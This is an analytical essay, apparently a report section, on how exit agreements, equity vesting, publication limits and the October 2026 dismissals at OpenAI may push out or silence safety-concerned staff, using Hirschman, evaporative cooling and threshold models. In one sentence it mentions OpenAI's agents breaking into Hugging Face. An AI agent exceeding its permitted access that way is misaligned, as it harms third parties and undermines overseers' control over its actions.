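Reorganisation is hardest on people whose work has no obvious place elsewhere. A specialist in biological weapons can test models from almost any team, but someone who assesses whether the whole company is ready for AGI may find that no other team wants that assessment. Reassignment does not always end the research, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had by then left OpenAI, told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that some former Superalignment members were on teams that let them work on similar projects.

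To judge whether OpenAI merged a team or closed it, an outsider would need to know what its members were doing a year later. The company's description would be fair if they ran the same kinds of tests and could still delay a launch, but not if they spent most of their time on product features. For Preparedness, it would also help to know who now decides how dangerous a new model is, and whether that person can overrule the people who want to release it.

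### Limits on publishing

Brundage's resignation also shows how publication rules can drive out someone who broadly approves of the company. He gave three main reasons for leaving, which he said were hard to rank. He lacked the time, and in some cases the freedom, to work and publish on every topic he thought important. He wanted to be less biased about the AI industry, and for others to see him that way. And he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do.

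He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some restrictions were reasonable in industry, "but for me the constraints have become too much". He linked this to OpenAI's prominence, since so many people now examined its publications from so many angles. A prominent company may send a paper to lawyers, security staff and press officers, each of whom can find a sensible reason to delay it. The author may then give up, even though no one set out to suppress the work.

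Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He had left OpenAI four months before the interview and gave no example of a paper it had blocked. OpenAI replied only in general terms, saying it agreed that rigorous debate about AI's risks was crucial.

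These limits probably push out policy researchers first. An engineer who invents a better way to monitor models can see colleagues use it even if the company never publishes the method, but a researcher who studies how governments should regulate AI achieves little until governments can read the results. Brundage thought policy research was more likely than safety and security work to be better done outside a company. He also recommended OpenAI as a place to work for many or most people, so his departure is weak evidence that he was more worried than colleagues who stayed.

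Companies have secrets to protect, and the papers they block or delay can help show whether secrecy is the reason for strict review. If it is, papers that reveal how a model works should be the hardest to publish, and papers about employment or regulation should usually get through. If the company is protecting its reputation or lobbying, an unwelcome finding about jobs could be harder to publish than a technical paper with good news. A company could disclose the number of papers it blocked or delayed, by subject and reason. Outsiders could also count the unflattering papers that appear, but a low count would be hard to interpret because researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper.

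### The 2024 exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, usually shares or options to buy shares. This equity "vests" in stages, meaning employees earn the right to it by staying for an agreed time. People who leave normally keep what has vested and lose the rest. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put vested equity at risk too.

AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. They also had to promise never to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, risked losing vested equity that could be worth millions of dollars. AIWI says the practice appears to go back to 2017.

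Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed this in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum, and said the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later put its value at $1.7–2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, but he was free to talk about the exit agreement because he had not signed it. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the agreements in Vox, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours.

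Altman apologised that weekend. The Hindu's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* reported that he wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. AIWI notes that Vox later published evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of and approved the provision. By 24 May OpenAI was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clause, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other, according to a statement in Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five had publicly confirmed their release.

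OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, and that may well be true. The threat could work anyway as long as people believed OpenAI might act on it, and the secrecy clause made it difficult for former staff to compare their experiences. Kahn's sources asked to remain anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Those fears affected what people were willing to say while OpenAI was breaking up the Superalignment team, when the public had the most reason to want to hear from them.

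These terms probably did little to drive people out. They mainly silenced people who were already leaving, especially those with most of their wealth in OpenAI shares. Kokotajlo was in that position and still refused the terms, so strong conviction could outweigh the money, but refusing would have been much easier financially for a colleague with other savings.

A company can have innocent reasons for such terms. Lawyers often copy clauses from older contracts, and Anthropic's standard severance agreements also included non-disparagement terms until the company removed them in 2024. But severance is usually extra money in return for a promise, while OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had already earned. The dispute over what Altman knew matters because the best evidence of intent would be who approved the clause and whether anyone warned them how it would affect critics.

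### Share prices and the cost of leaving

Employees who leave OpenAI lose their unvested equity, whether or not they criticise the company. Those who criticise it also risk losing their vested equity. Withdrawing the exit agreements reduced that risk but did not make it cheaper to leave.

In an invented example, V is $2 million, U is $1 million and the employee puts p at 50%. Leaving quietly costs $1 million, and leaving to criticise costs an expected $2 million. Once the company credibly gives up the threat, p falls to zero and both cost $1 million. If the shares then rise tenfold, leaving costs $10 million, but the leaver keeps $20 million and can afford to resign much more easily.

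Criticising the company from inside also puts more money at risk as an employee's unvested equity grows. If speaking up adds five percentage points to the chance of dismissal, the expected loss rises from $50,000 to $500,000 when unvested equity grows from $1 million to $10 million. An employee who had barely considered the risk might then think hard before speaking up.

Anthropic's staff faced this trade-off with very large sums at stake when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) puts the average employee's holding at about $44 million, though a few very large holdings raise that average. The share tracker Hill.com estimated that about 2,800 of the 5,300 staff held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires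 on Paper*. These figures are estimates of paper value, and some of the equity has not vested.

A company that runs the only sale of its shares can decide who takes part, but it loses most of that power after a listing, when anyone can buy the shares on an exchange. Anthropic included former staff in an earlier buyback. Current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI has held a buyback worth nearly $7 billion but may not list until 2027, so its staff remain more dependent on their employer.

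Anthropic's staff still cannot sell all their shares at once. They could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the amount, price and date of each sale in advance. The prospectus also applies the first stages of this schedule to former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The limits on selling therefore give staff less reason to stay than their unvested equity does.

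Early employees are likely to find it easiest to leave, since they tend to hold the most shares and have had the most time to vest them. Recent recruits would give up more relative to what they have already vested. If many early staff resign after the listing, some will be leaving in protest and others because they have enough money, and outsiders could easily confuse the two. Few had left by the time of the listing. Andrew Benson, whom CNN interviewed about the windfall, said Anthropic had seen very little attrition and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving. They may also have stayed because they liked the work or agreed with the company.

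Employees who plan to give their money away may have more reason to stay. Someone with $20 million may have little personal use for another $10 million, but a charity could use it. Anthropic also matches share pledges from its longer-serving staff three to one, up to half of their vested holding. A worried employee could therefore stay so that they can fund safety work elsewhere. Others have left, such as Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who has pledged to donate his equity.

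Vesting is common across Silicon Valley and applies to employees regardless of their views on AI safety, so it's weak evidence of an attempt to control critics. Better evidence would be a company giving outspoken staff smaller new equity grants than colleagues with similar performance reviews, or leaving former critics out of a share buyback.

### Access to information and outsiders

Safety staff can also lose influence because they cannot see the information they need or discuss it with outsiders. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is relevant here because of its effect on colleagues who kept their jobs. In its first statement to The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Such policies cover what employees look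 at as well as what they share, and investigating an accident involves looking at a lot of sensitive material.

OpenAI does not forbid contact with outsiders. In a statement printed in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. But Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers fired, wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She was defending herself, but her point about uncertainty does not depend on whether OpenAI retaliated. Even if all three broke a clear rule, colleagues who don't know which rule it was cannot be sure they are following it.

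Such uncertainty most affects staff who deal with evaluators or who came from outside safety organisations and still have friends there. Those contacts also make it easier to leave for another job. Others may stay but stop taking their contacts' calls. The company then keeps its safety researchers, but outsiders learn less from them.

Companies have serious reasons to control information. A stolen model could be dangerous as well as costly, and Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI board members criticised the company's security. Safety staff can reasonably want both tighter protection against theft and more freedom to consult evaluators, even though each makes the other harder.

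It would help to know whether a company enforces its rules as strictly on engineers and salespeople who talk to business partners as on safety staff who talk to evaluators, and how it treats staff who ask beforehand what they may say. An employer worried mainly about leaks has good reason to answer such questions quickly and in writing, because staff who know the limits are less likely to cross them. Slow or vague answers could come from an employer that prefers its staff to be nervous, or from an overworked legal department. The first explanation is more likely if safety staff wait much longer than everyone else.

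## The view that pressure leaves a less cautious workforce

A safety researcher who cannot get chips, permission to publish or a clear answer about the rules can usually find another job. If the researchers most bothered by this treatment are the ones who leave, the remaining staff will be a little less bothered on average after each round of departures, even if nobody who stays has changed their mind. Much of the commentary on AI companies assumes this happens. The underlying theory is older than the companies, and it depends on conditions that the commentary tends to leave out.

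### Who leaves first

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argued that a fall in quality can drive away different customers than a price rise does. A firm that raises its price first loses the customers who barely thought the product worth buying. When quality falls, the firm may first lose people who used to value its product highly, because the decline bothers the most demanding customers far more than those who never paid much attention to quality. One of his examples was state schools. When standards slip, the parents who care most about education are quick to choose a private school, and the state school loses those who would have pressed hardest for improvement.

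The same logic applies to staff. Suppose two researchers rate their jobs in points. One cares a lot about safety and rates her job at 100, while the other cares little and rates his at 60. A competitor with better safety standards offers them both a post. Allowing for the trouble of moving, she rates the offer at 80 and he rates it at 40, so both stay. Then their employer's safety standards fall, which lowers her rating of her current job by 40 points and his by 5. She now rates her job at 60, below the competitor's offer, so she leaves, even though she was the happier of the two before the decline. He rates his at 55, still above the offer, so he stays.

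Hirschman added that the most demanding people leave first only if they have something better to go to. Without the competitor, her next-best option might be worth 50, and she would stay, with more reason to complain than any of her colleagues. He also thought people, especially loyal ones, would put off leaving for as long as they believed complaining might work.

Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI fits the argument well. His long disagreement with its leaders reached what he called "a breaking point", as Fortune (2025) reported, and he could do similar research at Anthropic. But someone who distrusts every developer has to look outside the companies for a better alternative. When Miles Brundage resigned, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier AI company was ready for AGI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

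In an essay that shares the book's title and first appeared in 1974, Hirschman (1980) considered how leaders can use exit and voice for their own purposes. Every organisation needs some of both to learn how it is doing, and too much of either will break it up. But its leaders may encourage whichever unsettles them least. Fidel Castro let hundreds of thousands of discontented Cubans emigrate, which in Hirschman's view spared him the secret police he would have needed to control them.

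An AI company that made leaving easy and penalized complaints would have much the same policy, even if no one had planned it. OpenAI's exit agreements before May 2024 came close to this.

The essay also has some evidence that exit weakens voice. J. S. MacDonald compared rural provinces of Italy in the decade before the First World War and found that socialist votes and labour militancy were high where few people emigrated and low where many did. But MacDonald attributed the difference to land tenure and other features of local farming, which could have made some provinces more militant than others even if nobody had left.

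### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider published a model in which a workforce becomes more alike even if the organisation is not declining and does not punish its critics. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe it as a cycle in which an organisation attracts people who resemble its members, selects the applicants who resemble them most, and loses those who turn out not to fit.

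At an AI company, the cycle might begin when graduates worried about safety read about the resignations and apply elsewhere. Interviewers might then prefer candidates who seem excited about the product. A worried engineer who gets hired anyway might leave after two years of losing the same argument. None of this requires a manager to retaliate against anyone, so if the model is right, a company could win every lawsuit over a disputed dismissal and still end up with a less cautious staff.

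The model predicts only that people will become more alike, not that they will become less cautious. Schneider thought founders strongly influenced the type of person an organisation converges on. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, so the model would predict that Anthropic keeps people who worry about safety and loses those who are more relaxed about it. It predicts a less cautious staff only where the leaders are, or have become, less cautious than their existing employees. Leike alleged such a change at OpenAI when he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". An early test of the model by Bretz, Ash and Dreher, *Do People Make the Place?*, found only weak support for it.

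### Evaporative cooling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described the exit part of this process in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). He wanted to explain why cults often become more fervent after a prophecy fails. He proposed that the sceptics leave, which raises the group's average fervour even if no individual has become more fervent. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which each member believes harder because people who have given away their possessions cannot bear to have been wrong.

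He took the name from a method of cooling atoms. Physicists hold a cloud of atoms in a trap whose barrier is a little higher than the atoms' average energy. Occasionally an atom moves fast enough to escape, and because it carries away more than the average energy, the atoms left behind are colder on average. The escaping atoms correspond to the sceptics in a cult or, on this view, to the staff at an AI company who most dislike where the company is going.

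Cognitive dissonance changes the views of individual members, while evaporative cooling changes the group through who leaves. An outsider who sees only the group's average cannot tell which has happened. Yudkowsky thought that departures could also change the views of those who stay. The sceptics had restrained everyone else, and once they have gone, the undecided hear arguments from only one side and may become more extreme.

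He concluded that groups should be slow to expel dissenters. If a group expels its outliers, its position shifts and someone else becomes the outlier. He also suggested, with less confidence, that a person known for disagreeing with everything makes milder disagreement look reasonable. Mikita Balesni publicly warned that AI might kill everyone, so a colleague who asked for two more weeks of testing would have seemed moderate next to him. With him gone, the same request could be the most extreme position in the meeting.

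Yudkowsky's evidence was a handful of anecdotes. In one, a small faction on a mailing list insulted the list's libertarians until most of them left and most of the libertarians who stayed stopped posting, and the remaining group moved well to the left. Part of that shift was a change in membership, and part was only a change in what readers saw, because some libertarians were still on the list but silent. Yudkowsky did not count how many left and how many went silent, so the anecdote does not show how far the members' beliefs moved.

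### What people have claimed about OpenAI

Press coverage of OpenAI usually makes the filtering claim without discussing the theory behind it. When Ilya Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in May 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that a series of exits had raised the question of whether the company's safety team was "gradually being hollowed out". That August, Kokotajlo told the magazine that OpenAI had lost nearly half the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, an estimate that Fortune repeated the following January. Obsolete described Brundage as one of the last of the company's early safety-focused staff.

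The description of Brundage is the weakest of these pieces of evidence, because early employees of every kind, including those who built the products, become rare in a company that grows as fast as OpenAI has.

Kokotajlo's estimate is more useful, although he is a critic who had left the company. It suggests that a small group lost a large share of its members. But everybody in that group worked on long-term risk, so those who stayed may have been as worried as those who left. If they were, OpenAI was left with a smaller group that held the same views. To say that the company as a whole became less cautious, one would also need to know how many other employees left over the same period and whom it hired.

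An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called OpenAI arguably the best place in the world for top researchers who are seriously worried about AI, and concluded that their departures revealed something about the company that ordinary resignations would not. This inference is reasonable if the premise holds, but Leike's move to Anthropic suggests that he no longer thought OpenAI was the best place. In that case, his resignation is evidence that he preferred Anthropic, and much weaker evidence that he thought OpenAI had become hopeless.

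Lawfare also pointed out that after OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, the safety-focused directors lost their positions. This is a clearer example of filtering than any of the staff departures. A board is so small that losing two or three members can quickly change its outlook, whereas a company of thousands would need many departures, or years of them.

### A company of 1,000 people

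A simple calculation gives a rough number of years. Suppose a company always has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom (20%) are highly concerned about the dangers of its products. Each year, 30% of the concerned employees and 10% of the others leave. The company fills every vacancy, and 20% of its recruits are concerned.

In the first year, 60 concerned employees leave and 140 stay. Of the other 800 employees, 80 leave. The company fills the 140 vacancies, and 28 of the new hires are concerned. It now has 140 + 28 = 168 concerned employees, or 16.8% of its workforce.

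For any starting share x, the concerned employees who stay make up 0.7x of the company. The vacancies are 0.3x + 0.1(1 − x), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.2x. A fifth of them go to concerned recruits, which adds 0.02 + 0.04x. Therefore:

next share = 0.7x + 0.02 + 0.04x = 0.74x + 0.02

The share, x, stops falling when next year's share equals this year's, so x = 0.74x + 0.02, which gives x = 0.02 / 0.26, or about 7.7%. At that point the company has about 77 concerned employees. About 23 of them leave each year, and 23 concerned recruits replace them. The share falls halfway from 20% to 7.7% in a little over two years.

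The resting point has a more general formula. If *a* is the yearly departure rate of concerned staff, *b* is the rate for everyone else and *r* is the concerned share of recruits, then the share settles where:

x / (1 − x) = [r / (1 − r)] × (b / a)

In the example this is (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.1 / 0.3) = 1/12, or one concerned employee for every twelve others, which is again 7.7%. The departure rates affect the final share only through their ratio, so a company that lost 3% of its concerned staff and 1% of the others each year would reach the same share, but much more slowly. If the rates were 15% and 10%, the share would settle at 14.3%. If both groups left at 30%, the company would have an alarming number of safety resignations, but they would not lower the share of concerned staff.

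In the results below, recruitment matters as much as departures. All four versions start with a concerned share of 20% and departure rates of 30% and 10%.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of recruits are concerned | 16.8% | 10.4% | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 10% of recruits are concerned | 15.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Recruits are as concerned as current staff | 16.8% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0% |
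| 20% of recruits are concerned, but concerned staff leave faster as they become rarer | 16.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% |

Hiring people who are as concerned as the current staff has the worst result of the four versions, and it is roughly what Schneider's model would predict. In the first version, the decline stops only because concerned recruits keep arriving at the same rate, however few concerned colleagues they will have. If recruits instead mirror the current staff, fewer concerned people are hired as the concerned share falls, and that share drifts towards zero.

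A single bad year has a much smaller effect. If, after the first year, concerned staff returned to the same 10% departure rate as everybody else, their share of the workforce would regain a tenth of the remaining shortfall each year and reach 18.1% five years later. The share would usually recover faster at a growing company. The filtering view therefore depends on a lasting gap in departure rates, rather than one dramatic month such as May 2024.

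The departure rates in the example are invented. No AI company has published departure rates by how worried its staff are, and collecting them would probably require asking employees questions they might prefer not to answer. The example also sorts everyone into two groups and assumes that nobody changes their mind, which is a large assumption in an industry where the evidence about danger changes every few months.

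### When allies leave

Concerned staff may leave faster as their numbers fall. Someone who objects to a launch is more likely to delay it, and less likely to get a reputation for being difficult, if others in the room agree. In a meeting of ten people drawn at random from a company where 20% of staff are concerned, a concerned employee has an 87% chance of finding at least one ally among the other nine. If only 7.7% of staff are concerned, the chance is 51%. If objecting becomes riskier and achieves less, leaving looks better, and each departure slightly weakens the case for staying. Losing allies could also lead people to stay and say nothing, which is the subject of threshold models of speaking out.

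The last row of the table adds this feedback. The departure rate of concerned staff starts at 30% and rises by one percentage point for every point that their share of the company falls. Their share settles at 5.3% instead of 7.7%, with nearly 45% of them leaving each year. The share does not fall to zero as long as a fifth of recruits are concerned. The main danger to it is that concerned people stop applying or the company stops hiring them.

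Departures could also make it easier for the remaining safety staff to object. A company with only a few people able to run credible safety tests may treat them better, because they would be hard to replace and because governments and customers want to see the tests. This probably protects technical specialists more than staff whose work the company would not miss.

### Why the most concerned might stay

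Hirschman himself gave a reason to doubt that the people who care most will always leave first. Some organisations do harm that a member cannot escape by leaving. Parents who move their child to a private school still have to live among people whom the state school educated badly. Likewise, a researcher who thinks an AI system could kill everyone is no safer after changing jobs. The more worried she is, the more reason she has to stay, provided she thinks her presence does any good. Hirschman also warned that as things get worse, a member may feel less able to leave, and that this feeling can last a very long time.

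In his later essay, which bears even more directly on AI safety, Hirschman argued that customers will go elsewhere over an ugly car but protest over an unsafe one, because many people find it rewarding to take part in a public cause. He also noted that American universities worried about pollution or racial discrimination tended to keep their shares in the companies concerned and use them to press for change. If staff behave in the same way, concern about safety should produce more voice and less exit than concern about office politics. But staff who protest may lose their salary or a reference they need, which are risks that Hirschman's customers and universities did not face.

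Money can also keep people from leaving. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa disputes that power comes only from being able to leave easily, and argues that limits on exit help produce collective action. Unvested equity is one such limit, and may partly explain why OpenAI still had 394 employees willing to sign a petition for slower AI development in 2026, more than two years after the Superalignment team lost its leaders.

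That petition counts somewhat against the filtering view, because hundreds of concerned people would be unlikely to remain at OpenAI if pressure had been removing them for years. But the signers may have joined after 2024, or they may have become worried only recently, for example after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of the workforce signed, and there is no similar petition from 2023 for comparison.

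The filtering view also depends on unconcerned staff staying, but they have their own reasons to leave. At least seven researchers left OpenAI for Meta in 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and some may well have moved for the money. The same article cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, including Brad Lightcap, a former finance and operations chief who wanted to start something new, and Fidji Simo, who moved to a part-time advisory role after being diagnosed with a chronic illness. Articles about safety rarely mention such departures, but the calculation should include them. If the departure rates in the example were reversed, so that 30% of the unconcerned and 10% of the concerned left each year, the concerned share would rise from 20% to about 43%.

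Competitors have reason to recruit the people who are best at making models more powerful, and some of those people also worry about where this work leads. Poaching could therefore either raise or lower the average level of concern among the staff who remain. Determining which would require knowing the views of the people who moved, and most of them have never stated their views publicly.

In a dismissal, unlike a resignation, the company chooses who leaves. A manager cannot see how worried employees are, only what they say and do. So even a company that set out to punish its critics would select people for being outspoken, and they need not be the most concerned. Ryan Beiermeister objected to erotica on ChatGPT, a much smaller concern than human extinction. Tomek Korbak had been glad that OpenAI let him criticise it. People who argue with their employer often still think it can improve.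 A colleague who has given up hope, and may be staying only until more shares vest, may be more frightened but say much less.

Dismissals are also too few to shift the workforce's average level of caution much unless they lead many others to leave or put off many applicants. But they could greatly change what managers hear even if few others left or stayed away. If most of the objections came from ten people, a company that dismissed all ten would lose most of its warnings while keeping nearly all of its worried employees.

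## The view that pressure silences staff more than it replaces them

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026 and kept thousands of other employees. Three departures barely change the average level of concern in a staff that size. People who think that pressure mainly silences staff can accept this, since they claim that the colleagues who remain believe what they did before but are now less willing to say it.

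### Keeping quiet and pretending to agree

*Organizational Silence* (2000), by the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, offers a theory of why, in some organisations, most of the staff know about a problem and nobody tells the people in charge. The theory starts with managers, who dislike criticism as much as anyone and find it easiest to dismiss when it comes from below. They may also assume that staff are out for themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers who think this way tend to make decisions centrally, seldom ask for feedback and react badly when they get it.

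Employees then tell each other what they have seen and heard. One saw a manager ignore a colleague's objection, another heard that someone who complained missed a promotion, and together they conclude that speaking up is pointless, dangerous or both. Morrison and Milliken called this shared belief a "climate of silence". Employees who have never been punished can pick it up from colleagues. It can also persist after managers become more tolerant, because nobody finds out until someone risks objecting.

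Staff may stay silent because they think speaking up is dangerous or because they think it is pointless. A promise not to punish critics might reassure people who are afraid, but it gives people who expect managers to ignore their objections no reason to speak.

An employee can also say something she doesn't believe. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, people deciding what to say in public weigh how their words might affect the outcome, how others will reward or punish them, and how uncomfortable they would be misrepresenting what they think. One voice in a large group rarely changes the outcome, so the choice mostly depends on the other two. An engineer who thinks a launch is reckless might say in a meeting that the tests look fine if objecting could hurt her chances of promotion and lying wouldn't bother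 her too much.

Her remark then adds to the pressure on the next speaker, who hears one more colleague apparently in favour. Most people in the room can end up not sharing the consensus, while each of them thinks they are in the minority. This misleads a manager more than silence does, because a manager who notices that nobody has spoken can at least ask.

According to Transformer, 95% of OpenAI staff signed a letter in November 2023 demanding that the board resign and reinstate Sam Altman, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appear not to have signed. All four had left by the end of May 2024. Some people may have signed because a missing name is easy to spot when almost everyone else has signed. But most had good reason to mean it, since the company that employed them and paid them partly in equity was in chaos. Leike also called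 on the board to resign, so not signing did not reliably indicate support for the board.

### How one missing person can silence the rest

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that what a group does can depend on a single member. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to staff objecting to a product launch. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before that person will. A person with a threshold of 0 will speak first, while one with a threshold of 30 waits for 30 others.

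If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, person 0 objects first. One objector is enough for person 1 to object, two are enough for person 2, and this continues until all 100 have objected.

If only person 1 is removed, person 0 still objects, but person 2 needs two objectors and sees one. Person 2 therefore stays quiet, as does everyone after. Only one of the 99 remaining employees speaks, although the average threshold has barely risen, from 49.5 to 49.99. An outsider would probably conclude that the first company's staff were in revolt and that the second company just had one eccentric employee.

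Removing the person with threshold *k* always leaves exactly *k* people speaking.

| Threshold of the person removed | Average threshold of the rest | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody removed | 49.50 | 100 |
| 0 | 50.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 49.99 | 1 |
| 10 | 49.90 | 10 |
| 50 | 49.49 | 50 |
| 99 | 49.00 | 99 |

If the company dismissed someone at random, about half the staff would still speak, on average. But a company is more likely to dismiss outspoken people, fairly or not, and they tend to have low thresholds for speaking.

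The example is fragile by design, because each threshold belongs to exactly one person and any gap breaks the chain. Having more than one person ready to speak early protects a staff from a single dismissal, but not from several at once. If the company instead has 200 staff, two at each threshold, it can remove one of the pair at threshold 1 and everyone else still speaks. Two people start, the remaining person at threshold 1 makes three, and the rest follow. But if the company removes any three of the four most outspoken employees, at most one of the other 197 speaks.

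Three people are a tiny part of OpenAI, but an employee deciding whether to object probably looks to a few dozen close colleagues. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang could have been three of the four most outspoken people in such a group. Nobody has measured the thresholds of OpenAI's staff, so the model shows only that an effect of this size is possible.

Dismissals can also raise the thresholds of people who stay. If the threshold of all 100 employees in the first example rises by one, nobody speaks, even though nobody has left, because nobody has a threshold of 0 any more. If person 1 has gone but a believable promise lowers every remaining threshold by one, all 99 speak again.

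The simplest version of Granovetter's model counts every voice equally, but real employees don't. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signature list for a July 2026 petition to slow AI development, includes OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety. Once people like that have signed, a junior researcher risks little by joining them. The petition is therefore good evidence that many staff were willing to express a worry their bosses shared, but weaker evidence that they would have contradicted their bosses. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers, about 24%, withheld their names. Some may have feared their employer, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online.

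### What surveys of AI employees have found

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how many AI employees are afraid to raise a concern. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) drew on an anonymous survey by OAISIS, a group that supports whistleblowers. It reported that staff either did not know how to report concerns or feared retaliation for reporting them, but it quoted three employees and left the numbers for a later publication.

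One of the three expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another thought that an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for an urgent problem, but would have preferred a more structured channel. The third had not known of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The first answer is the most useful because it suggests that a company's promise not to fire people for raising concerns does not address everything staff fear, such as losing interesting projects.

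*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* contains the same sentence about subtle consequences, which the campaigners attribute to an interview with an insider. Treating the survey and the interviews as separate evidence would therefore probably count that person twice. Another insider told the campaigners that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the company's whistleblowing procedures. If that feeling is common, few of the people a policy protects may have read it, even if the policy is excellent.

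AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has designed a more detailed survey with Coventry University. Anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. AIWI asks what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them. It has promised a report, but no results appeared to be public by mid-November 2026.

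AIWI has to check that its respondents are real employees without learning who they are. Every question is optional, including the employer's name, so AIWI recruits through particular routes that give it some idea of who is answering, includes trivia that only insiders would know, and looks for inconsistent answers. On its survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The promise may cover only data that could identify someone, but a nervous employee could reasonably decide not to take the survey after reading both statements.

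The survey results could overstate or understate how common fear is. People with a grievance have more reason to fill in a survey about speaking up, but the most frightened people may not dare to answer.

Any figure for AI companies would also need to be compared with one for ordinary workplaces. In Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, 33% said fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting issues at work. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it benefits from a high number, and people are not very good at predicting what they would do. Still, if a third of the staff at an AI company gave the same answer, fear would be about as common there as in other workplaces, although it might do more harm.

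### Speaking without a name

Some employees keep speaking up but stop giving their names. In March 2024, TIME reported that staff at some of the leading AI companies had privately shared worries with Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on AI's dangers. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said the firm had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid a catastrophe. AIWI has summarised 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, including six about OpenAI and five about xAI.

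Because of such cases, a lack of named whistleblowers is hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute knew of no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic between summer and November 2025. There may have been little to report, or staff may have been speaking only anonymously.

Companies can also make anonymity harder. AIWI says OpenAI built a tool that uses internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information. AIWI relied on public reports and did not ask the companies to comment. Any business with valuable secrets might want such a tool for reasons unrelated to safety. But an employee thinking of telling a journalist about a skipped test would have the same reason to fear it as an employee selling model designs.

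### OpenAI after the October dismissals

Staff at OpenAI could express strong worries shortly before the dismissals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an "existential debate" inside the company in September. It quoted a blog post by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. A chief scientist can say this at less risk than a new recruit can, but hearing him say it may make the recruit more willing to speak up.

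The dismissed researchers agree that the culture had been open. In their letter of 8 October, Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had been able to "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Their praise is more believable because the employer had just dismissed them, but it also helps their argument by sharpening the contrast with what they say happened next.

They wrote that the dismissals and the talk about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They attributed this mostly to uncertainty. If conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, they argued, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess where the limits were. Staff who have to guess will probably avoid far more subjects than the rules forbid.

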